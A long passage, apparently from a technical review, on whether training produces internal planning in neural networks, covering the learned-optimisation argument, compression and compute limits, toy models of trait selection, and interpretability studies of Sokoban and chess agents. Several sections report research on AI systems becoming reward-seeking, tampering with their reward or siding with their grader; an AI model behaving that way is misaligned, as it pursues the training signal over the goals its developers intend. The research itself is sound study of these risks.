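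With neural networks, the decision-time planner did as well as the background planner or better. The background planner trained its value estimates on simulated steps, so errors in the model could become errors in the estimates. The decision-time planner trained its estimates only on real steps and used the model only to choose actions. Alver and Precup also tested both planners on unfamiliar versions of a task in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. The decision-time planner did significantly better at every level of difficulty, since it could plan again in each new version.

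### Why the maze results differ

The maze tests by Sobal and colleagues show that a planner can handle new layouts after very little training, at least in simple navigation, but planning may not be the only reason it did better than the policies. The planner learned to predict movement, and random movement is good training data for that. The policies had to learn to reach distant goals from recordings in which the agent seldom went far. A policy trained on better recordings, or on many more mazes, might have closed much of the gap.

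Differences in training may also explain why search helped so little in the new Pac-Man mazes. MuZero's model learns mostly from what its own policy does, while the planner in Sobal and colleagues' tests learned from random movements. MuZero also relies on a learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong in a new maze, whereas Sobal and colleagues' planner only measures how close each predicted state is to the goal. To separate these explanations, researchers could give both agents the same training data and method of evaluating predicted states, then test each in new mazes with its search on and off.

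## Whether training selects for internal planning

The chess programs and maze planners of the last two sections search because engineers wrote a search procedure for them. A network that learns from reward alone starts without one, so it will plan only if training builds a planner in its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this on some tasks. First, when situations vary too much to prepare for each one, a network does better if it can work out its response at decision time. Second, a search procedure may describe a good policy much more briefly than writing out the policy in full.

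"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) didn't predict that training would always produce internal search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on that game doesn't need to search. The paper also suggested that many networks of the time were probably just collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them.

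### Dividing the work between training and the network

Their toy model measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits are enough to pick one policy out of 1,024. Training has P bits to spend on tasks of N kinds, each of which needs a completely different policy. The trained network can add x bits of its own by searching when it meets a task, but it costs training f(x) bits to build a network that can do this. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning stored responses, and training has to divide them among the N kinds. Each task therefore gets a total of

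(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. The second term isn't divided by N because the network only has to search on the task in front of it. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so it pays to improve the search until one more bit of it would cost N bits of training.

The paper leaves f unspecified. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search is harder to build than the one before.

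| Kinds of task | Bits of search | Bits of tuning per task | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two kinds of task, but when there are 100, training uses its whole budget on search, and a larger budget would lead to more search.

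The change can also be abrupt. An incomplete search procedure may be useless, so suppose that building any search at all requires an extra 500 bits. Then the best network doesn't search if there are 44 or fewer kinds of task, and relies entirely on search if there are 45 or more.

These results depend on the assumption that no two kinds of task share a useful rule. One short set of rules covered every arrangement of blocks that Chapman's Blockhead could face, so for this purpose N was close to 1.

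The model also assumes that a searcher is equally hard to build however varied the tasks are. Critics pointed out that practical search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the network has no loops but very hard in general, so it helps a solver a lot to know which case it is in. If a searcher needs separate knowledge for each kind of task, f grows with N. With f(x) = N·x², the best amount of search is half a bit, regardless of N. Hubinger and colleagues accepted that the difficulty of building a searcher would depend on the tasks to some extent, but they expected tasks to differ mainly in how much optimisation they need.

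Another early objection was that a learned searcher may not judge its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences well enough for its search to generalise. The model counts x in full even if the network's predictions are wrong, but misdirected search can make performance worse. The planners in the previous section sometimes did worse the longer they searched.

### A search procedure as a compressed policy

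The second reason applies even when training uses a single task. Suppose a network must find its way through one enormous maze with three ways on at each junction. Recording the right turn takes about 1.6 bits per junction. A maze-solving program a thousand characters long takes 8,000 bits, so it is shorter than the list of turns if the route has more than about 5,000 junctions. The program also solves every other maze. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a general maze solver even if training used only one maze.

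Selection for internal planning should be strongest in games like chess, where positions vary enormously but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them. It should be absent when a network learns to match pictures with random labels, because the labels follow no pattern that the network could compress.

Another reason evolution favored compression is that the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections separately. The human genome has about three billion letters, while the brain has on the order of a hundred trillion connections. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly. Deep learning adjusts every connection directly, so it doesn't have this bottleneck, and human brains are therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than they first appear.

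### What fits into one pass

Critics of the compression argument objected that it ignores how much computation a program needs. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it, checks whether it is in order, and repeats until it is. This takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles for ten items and more than two billion billion for 20. Programmers often accept a slow program because it is short and easy to write, and their own time costs more than the computer's.

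A neural network's designers fix the amount of computation in advance, and training adjusts the parameters to make the best use of it. Suppose a network has 50 layers and each performs 100 million multiplications. If evaluating a plan takes 50 million multiplications, the network can compare 100 plans and do nothing else, or it can use all five billion to make a single, much better judgement. Critics thought search would often perform worse than the single judgement, so they expected training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

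Braun's chess networks allow a rough comparison between search and better judgement. The smaller network needed about 100 times as many simulations per move to match the larger one, which is about 13 times its size. If computation grows in proportion to size, the larger network reached the same strength with roughly an eighth of the computation. In that comparison, improving the network's judgement was clearly more efficient than adding search. But 100 simulations also raised the larger network's rating by nearly 800 points. To find out whether that search was worth the computation, Braun would have had to compare this result with a network about 100 times larger playing without search.

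### Cheaper search and the word "search"

Defenders of the compression argument replied that only the crudest search tries every plan. A good route finder estimates the remaining distance from each cell and continues from the most promising one, so it may never search most of the building. It can get its estimates by solving an easier problem, such as finding a route assuming all the doors are open. Such methods work on a wide range of problems. People solving a hard problem may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly, because they spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

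The critics agreed with much of this but thought it supported their own view. As an agent's estimates improve, it needs to search less. With perfect estimates, the robot would walk straight to the laboratory without considering any wrong turns.

Part of this dispute was about the meaning of "search". The critics called a process a search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates before returning one. Their opponents used the word for any method for solving a broad class of problems. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, is a search only in the second sense, since it computes the answer without trying any wrong ones. Decision-time planning has to be a search in the first sense, but it may evaluate only a handful of candidates.

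Two disagreements remain whichever definition one prefers. The first is about what happens to internal search as networks grow. One critic suspected that if a network played chess by something like an internal tree search, a larger network with the same training would stop searching, because it would have room for better heuristics. One of the people who made the original argument expected instead that a policy network would have to search more to match the full AlphaZero. Researchers could test this by looking inside networks of several sizes.

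In Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a learned optimiser explicitly represents its objective, so the objective can stay the same while the options change. Humans plan, but they don't seem to have one such objective. Someone may set out to raise a family, then decide that public service is more fulfilling. A network could also have broad problem-solving abilities without a separate part that represents its objective. If so, there may be no single answer to which objective it would pursue in unfamiliar situations. This doesn't make the network safe, since an agent whose goals change unpredictably could be more dangerous than one with a fixed goal.

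### Which way each pressure pushes

A preference for short descriptions favours search, but it isn't clear how strong this preference is in practice. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts all of a network's parameters slightly to improve its results. It doesn't measure program length, but it may still favour simple policies, because more settings of the parameters produce them. Suppose a network has 100 on-off parameters, and one policy depends on 30 of them and another on 60. Then 2^70 settings give the first policy and only 2^40 give the second, so training that starts from a random setting is much more likely to find the first.

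*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an experiment in which this kind of simplicity seems to matter. An agent had to reach a cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it went reliably towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and only in the final phase did it go directly to the cheese. Its regret, meaning the reward it lost compared with the best policy, fell in steps while the estimated complexity of its policy rose in steps. The agent learned simple policies first and a more complex one when that brought more reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the final policy planned its route.

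This kind of simplicity also differs from program length. A program can define a loop once and run it a thousand times. In a network whose layers have separate parameters, training has to build each repetition again in another layer, so a search that repeats one operation no longer has such a short description. The compression argument is stronger for recurrent networks, which use the same parameters at every step.

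Penalising a network for each calculation it makes favours working out useful heuristics during training, which is the opposite of the effect of penalising program length. Hubinger and colleagues mention a speculative conjecture about the extreme case, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimiser. In an ordinary network, however, a pass uses the same amount of computation whether or not the network plans during it, so computation is limited but not penalised. It is penalised when a model reasons in writing and its developers penalise long answers.

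The number of calculations a network can do in sequence also matters. A wide, shallow network can plan, but it may have to do far more calculations in total. The breadth-first search of the robot's building, wired into a circuit, takes 99 rounds. A network with 30 layers that did one round per layer could only find routes of up to 30 steps. It could instead use a method that needs fewer rounds. If the first layer records which pairs of cells are one step apart, the next can find the pairs within two steps of each other by checking for a cell in between, and the one after that can find the pairs within four. Seven doublings cover routes of up to 128 steps, which is more than the building needs. But each doubling takes about a million checks, so the network would do about seven million, where a breadth-first search needs at most 400.

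Some tasks don't allow such a shortcut, as far as anyone knows. Critics of the fixed-compute view proposed a game that starts with a random string of characters. On each turn the player adds A or B to the end, and a scrambling function called SHA-256 turns the result into a new string. The player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to leave no usable pattern, so no simple rule should win much more than half the time. A player who can compute the function in advance can test ten sequences of letters and will find a winning one about 99.9% of the time. But SHA-256 has 64 rounds, so testing one ten-turn sequence takes 640 rounds in a row. An ordinary network has far fewer layers than that, which makes it practically impossible to search in a single pass, even though search greatly improves the odds of winning.

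Complexity theorists have studied this limit in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, can compute only what certain circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can. Most of them believe that no such circuit can tell, for maps of every size, whether there is a route between two points. They also proved that transformers can do much more if they write down intermediate steps and read them back. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, some transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. This still leaves out many planning problems, including those in Jonsson and colleagues' proof if the usual beliefs about complexity hold. The theorems are also about what some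 setting of the parameters could compute, and training may never find that setting.

Recurrence and written reasoning both extend the chain of calculations, but recurrence can pass on more information at each step. A recurrent network can pass hundreds or thousands of numbers from one step to the next. In a transformer, a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, which is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. That may be enough to convey "try the office next", but to keep a detailed comparison of many routes, a transformer would have to write most of it out or recompute it.

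More memory can therefore favour either planning or stored responses. Planning needs working memory for the map and the unfinished plans, and Hubinger and colleagues argued that the ability to save intermediate results favours learned optimisers. Stored responses need space in the parameters. The full table for the robot's 20 doors takes 26 megabytes, so a small network can't hold it and has to find a more compact policy. A large network might memorise the table, which would remove a reason to search, but it can also represent more complicated algorithms, including searches that don't fit into a small network.

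If a few situations recur often, training selects only weakly for a planner to handle them. A network trained to maximise its average reward gains most from improving on the most common cases. Once it has learned these, its remaining errors are in rarer cases, and training may begin to favour a planner. Practice on a fixed set of problems can have the opposite effect. A child playing a new logic puzzle tries moves and backtracks, then recognises solutions sooner with practice, and returns to trial and error when the puzzles get harder. If a network's training problems never get harder, stored responses may gradually replace whatever search it used at first.

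Training may not produce planning even where planning would bring more reward. Gradient descent makes small changes, so it tends to find an algorithm only if performance keeps improving along the way. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a search may need a significant portion of its parts in place before it helps. Some tasks may still offer a gradual path. In the chess tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's value network, which looks one move ahead, was rated 215 points above its policy network, which doesn't. If looking one move ahead helps, a network could perhaps learn that first and extend it later. Recurrent networks seem especially suited to this, since they can improve a rough plan a little at every step. Researchers have looked for such planning in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

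Engineers can also change how strongly training favors internal planning. If they supply a tree search, the network inside it has less to gain from searching. Hubinger and colleagues suggested training separate systems for narrow tasks, so that no single system needs a general search. Training on text that people wrote may instead encourage internal planning. People plan, so a network that predicts what they will write may have to reproduce some of their planning, and it could reuse that machinery for its own choices. But a network that models a planner isn't necessarily choosing its own outputs by planning. The search may be one tool within a policy that otherwise consists of stored responses.

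### Varied training and the spread of strategies

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 100,000 training runs. If all the runs are in one environment, a routine specific to that environment is trained in all of them. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each environment's routine is trained in only 100 runs, while a skill that works in every environment is still trained in all 100,000. The 2019 toy model uses the same division by N, but recent work on reinforcement learning tries to describe how such a skill would spread during training.

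Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait of a model more or less common. Apollo Research checked the decomposition empirically on several training pipelines and models, which makes it useful for explaining what happened in a training run. How far varied training favours general strategies is a further question. The answer depends on how well each strategy carries over from one environment to another, which has to be measured separately for each strategy.

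A simpler piece of mathematics shows how a trait can spread although nobody rewards it directly. Biologists describe natural selection with the *Price equation*. In its most basic form, where a behaviour's share grows in proportion to its reward and nothing else changes, it reads

change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose a delivery robot plans its route on 20% of its runs and uses stored routines on the rest. It succeeds on 80% of the planned runs and 60% of the others, for an average of 64%. The covariance between planning and success is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.032. Dividing by the average success rate gives 0.05, the increase in planning's share. After one round of selection, the robot plans on 25% of its runs, even though training rewards only deliveries. If the stored routines improve until they also succeed 80% of the time, planning no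 longer has an advantage, so the covariance falls to zero and selection stops changing how often the robot plans.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this kind of account on a small policy stored as a table. The experimenters trained the policy with GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality. The experimenters varied the strength of this correlation and how common the trait was at the start. The reward function stayed the same, but the trait spread when its correlation with quality was positive and declined when it was negative. The experimenters also tested whether the equation could track traits in small language models.

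The Price equation describes selection among behaviours the model already has, but the model's skills change during training too. *Physics of RL*, a separate toy model, includes this. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how to get reward and acting on it, more likely to emerge. It divides training runs into those in which a model does this and those in which it uses skills specific to the task. It assumes that

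- either approach can become perfect with practice, and improves faster the more often the model uses it;
- both the skills and the habit of reasoning about reward carry over between environments to some degree;
- getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other.

In a single environment, training selects reward-seeking over task-specific skills if reward-seeking starts out more successful and the skills don't catch up too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake them. Adding environments has a similar effect to making both approaches faster to learn, and the approach that transfers better between environments benefits more. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments training needs before reward-seeking becomes dominant. In simulations where the environments differed from one another, reward-seeking still became more common as variety increased, as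 long as it was better on average and transferred at least as well as the task-specific skills.

The same reasoning could apply to planning, since it applies to any pattern of thought that helps in enough environments. But each condition may fail. Planning may transfer poorly between environments if each one needs a new world model, just as a searcher in the 2019 model may need separate knowledge for each kind of task. Planning and stored skills also help each other in practice, as in AlphaZero, whereas they are separate in the toy model. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. It proposes testing them on language models for which experimenters have measured, or even set, how much each approach helps and how well it transfers.

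A reader of *Physics of RL* also objected that it conflates whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as something to influence or takes it as given. A network can learn to tamper with its reward when training reinforces small accidents, without forecasting the result. An agent can also plan far ahead to score well without considering how to change the scoring. So even a clear finding that varied training produces reward-seeking would not show whether it produces planning.

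The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that later versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3. Both tests compared earlier and later versions of a model. To test the prediction about variety, researchers would have to train several copies of one model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments.

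## Planning found inside networks that play Sokoban and chess

Researchers can examine the internal computations of trained networks to find out whether training ever produces a planner in a network that nobody designed to plan. They have mostly studied networks that play board games, where a plan is easy to define and it is easy to check whether the network follows it. The network they understand best plays a puzzle game called Sokoban.

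### A warehouse with no undo

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner can't be moved, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in most of these experiments are eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone. They gave it no search procedure or simulator, and it never had to predict what the board would look like next. Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board. Each of its three layers updates a square's numbers using those of the same square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before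 each move, for nine rounds of computation. It also carries the numbers over to the next move, so a computation can continue across moves.

After a billion steps of practice, the agent solved 99% of new levels. Three networks with a built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%. The agent had practised only on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by just 3.5% on levels with seven. When the experimenters gave it time to think by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the extra time. Explicit search solved more of the hardest levels but took longer. A tree search guided by a small version of the agent solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a deeper version of the agent solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

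Guez and colleagues measured planning by behaviour alone, because they didn't want their definition to exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Their results were therefore good evidence that the agent did something like planning, but couldn't show how it chose its moves.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and noticed that it sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, though every step carries a penalty of 0.1 points. Most of the circles began within the first five steps of a level, when a mistake is most likely to ruin it. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for the first six steps, about three-quarters of these early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps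 standing still, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in 60% of levels. They also trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these agents often stood still instead of circling.

The agent thus seems to give up a little reward for more compute at decision time, although nobody designed it to. The extra time helps mainly on levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. On levels that the agent could solve only with six extra computation steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it ran without them.

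### Reading a plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a DRC agent using *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the level, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and which way. Each probe had just 160 parameters and received only the numbers for that square, so it could compute little by itself. The probes still did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the network's numbers. When drawn on the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

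To see whether these routes improved with time, the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. The predicted routes matched the agent's later moves better as the runs went on.

A probe can also pick up a by-product that has no influence on what the agent does, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether the agent's behavior would change. They made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for setting off along the long route to the start of that route. They counted a trial as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added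 random patterns of similar size.

| Where they edited | Agent's path | Random baseline | Box's path | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For boxes in the first layer, the random patterns worked surprisingly often and their success varied widely between sets, so this result is much weaker evidence than the rest. The other results leave little doubt that the agent uses the non-random patterns to choose its moves.

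These levels were simple and made by hand. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent push a box in a chosen direction only 49% of the time. Some attempts failed because the agent did not make pushes that would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three other directions worked. If they forced a worse plan on the agent and then stopped interfering, it usually made and followed a better one. An agent that had merely switched to another stored routine would have carried on with the worse plan.

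### How the network draws a route

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside the agent from the 2024 experiments. Its network has 96 *channels*, each with one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of these channels hold parts of the plan, and called them *path channels*. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there.

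Suppose a box has to move three squares to the right to reach its target. The network starts the route at both ends, with high values on the box's square and on the square just before the target. It then extends the route one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two parts meet. Bush and colleagues had already seen plans grow from both ends. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had AI research agents reinvestigate the network without Bush and colleagues' paper. The agents recovered about eight of the paper's eleven main findings but missed this pattern.

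The weights that extend a route encode where a push will take a box. The network was never trained to predict anything about the next board, but it seems to have learned part of a world model. The weights that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

Often several routes are possible. When two of them leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and soon only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Two boxes may also have to cross the same square at different times. To avoid a conflict, the network keeps pushes more than about ten moves away in separate channels, where the suppression doesn't reach them.

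To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers erased what these channels carried over from one move to the next. The network could still recompute their values from the current board, but the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

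### What happens at a wall

Walls put negative values into the path channels. When a growing route runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along the route through the same weights that extended it and erases the last few steps. A different route can then replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this in a large level where the route being drawn back from the target reached a fork. The network first continued the route straight ahead, because the weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning. The route hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. The negative value there spread back to the fork and weakened the first choice, so the route turned at the fork instead and eventually met the segment coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall.

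They repeated this on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Changing the sign of that value stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses.

This comes close to the earlier test for telling a planner from a robot that retrieves a finished routine, which was to change a prediction without directly changing the chosen route. The researchers changed whether the network treated a square as blocked, and its route changed too. This is the clearest known case of a trained network revising a plan at an obstacle. However, the wall was on the board from the start, so the network was correcting an unfinished plan. The delivery robot's shut door is more like a wall that appears halfway through a level. Bush and colleagues also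 give examples of their agent changing its plan when walls appear or disappear, although walls never changed during its training.

The same mechanism explains some of the agent's failures. Its values fade as a route gets longer, which doesn't matter on boards of the training size but does on much larger ones. The researchers replaced the network's output layers, which accept only one board size, and gave it a 40-by-40 version of the level with the fork. The route faded before it could connect. When they multiplied the weights that update the plan by 1.2, the agent solved the level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.) Scaling the weights also solved some of the long zigzag levels from the 2024 experiments, which the agent had failed no matter how much thinking time it had.

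### Is this a learned optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the agent is of this kind, and that their work settles whether such agents exist. In their 2024 paper, they had concluded with low confidence that the agent did not search by comparing the value of several plans. They had failed to find a number inside the network that measured how good each plan was.

The later work did find competing routes, but the network doesn't compare them by expected reward. Each step reduces the reward, so a shorter route is better. The researchers gave the network two partly drawn routes for one box, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one had two, it chose the short one. It seems to favour whichever route connects first or most strongly. In ordinary play that is usually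 the shortest route, because all routes grow at about the same speed.

The DRC agent generates candidate routes, checks them against the walls and lets them compete, which is search in a loose sense. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective, which is harder to find in this agent. Targets attract routes and walls repel them, but the preference for short routes exists only in the way routes grow. The search matters more for the question of consequentialism. The agent pushes a box to the right because it has worked out that the route containing that push will end at a target, so it meets the thin definition of consequentialist cognition.

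The competition between routes was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total, and the researchers found the same main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starts. At least in this kind of network, training had no great difficulty producing search, despite the worry that too many parts would have to be in place before any of them helped. The researchers still can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

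### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally searches, but its policy network also plays strongly without search. That network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about 80 times as many as the DRC agent. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and passes information between squares through units called *attention heads*.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the chess network Leela considers future moves. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move, removed the ones a weaker network could solve, and kept those Leela got right, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and delivers checkmate. If Leela looks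 ahead, it should have information about h4 in its internal activations when it chooses the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position while copying in the numbers for a single square from the altered one. In the middle layers, the square of the player's next move, h4 in the example, mattered far more than most others. Copying it in typically cut the probability Leela gave the correct move from 50% to 13%. Copying in even the most important square with no special role in each puzzle typically cut it only to about 37%.

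One attention head often carries information from the square of that later move back to the square of the present one. Removing only this link, out of the head's 4,096, reduced the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, and seem to compute what a piece could do after the later move. A probe predicted the player's next move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

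The evidence that Leela looks ahead in these positions is strong, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they don't claim that Leela does this in every position. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other chosen puzzles. The researchers also studied only the best line of play, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares different lines.

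### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for signs that Leela considers moves further ahead and compares options. The fifth move in a puzzle, counting both players' moves, often affected Leela's choice of the first. The seventh was close to the limit, since a probe predicted its square with low accuracy, though better than on a random network.

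For the comparison, Cruz found 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about a half. When Cruz disrupted the square of the later move in one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This would be expected if Leela computes where each line leads. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that a newer Leela network runs the computations behind different candidate moves largely in parallel.

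However, the look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position. The attention head that carries information back from later moves matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and it has more effect when checkmate is near. There would be no reason for such large differences if the network applied the rules of chess step by step. The head also responds to the same pattern of squares whether the pattern comes at the start of a line or later. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network seems likely to use something in between, such as learned shortcuts that each cover a common kind of sequence and can be chained together for a few moves.

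### Solutions found and then overridden

A network can look ahead correctly and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows this by working out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. The early layers tend to choose captures, and the later ones play much better chess. But in many puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move and the final layer chose a different one. Using the same filters, the researchers collected 8,648 of these puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. They kept only puzzles in which Leela could finish the winning line once it was given the first move.

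The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these cases. The later move still influenced Leela's preference for the winning move, and a probe could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles Leela solved. Leela has a separate output that estimates who is winning, and in 97% of cases it scored the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

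About 87% of the overridden solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured how the moves favoured at each layer would affect factors such as king safety, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured cautious moves. They then shifted the network's internal numbers in the opposite direction. The most effective shift made Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it recovered 71.7% of the overridden solutions. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

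This is good evidence that the preference for safety plays a part, but the 71.7% may overstate how much. Puzzles reward bold moves, so making Leela bolder should help even where it had not already found the answer. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same change solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Overall, it solved 519 puzzles in that set that it had previously failed, and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

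Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the error to the network putting too much weight on defending White's own position.

The training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the overridden puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the simulations went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games. The final layer makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament, the complete network was rated 2268, compared with 1670 for the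 policy read from the second-to-last layer.

So Leela's choice of move depends on both look-ahead and stored preferences about what good moves tend to look like, and in an unusual position the stored preferences can outweigh the look-ahead. This resembles the competition between habit and planning in the brain, except that nobody has found a part of Leela that estimates which of the two is more reliable. Finding a planner inside a network therefore isn't enough to predict what the network will do. Someone who expected Leela to play every checkmate its look-ahead finds would often have been wrong.

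### Networks made for boards

Both games are small, with fixed rules, a fully visible board and moves whose results are predictable. The networks also suit the games unusually well, because their designers built in part of the world model. The DRC agent has a set of numbers for each square and updates it from the neighbouring squares, and in Sokoban, a square's next state depends only on its neighbours. When Guez and colleagues replaced this layout with an ordinary recurrent network, the agent solved 74% of levels instead of 99%. Leela also has a slot for each square, and its input lists which squares a piece could reach from each one in a single move.

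The Sokoban results don't depend entirely on one design. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence, and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. But they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The chess studies do not settle the dispute over whether larger networks search more or less either, because Jenner and colleagues and Cruz both studied a single Leela network and used weaker ones only to select and alter the positions.

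## Planning in language models, inside the network and in written reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time. It can plan inside the network while computing the next token, as the Sokoban agent does while choosing a move, or it can write out a plan and read it back before acting. Researchers need probes and edits to find a plan inside the network. Anyone can read a written plan, but it may not influence what the model does next.

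### Choosing a word before it is due

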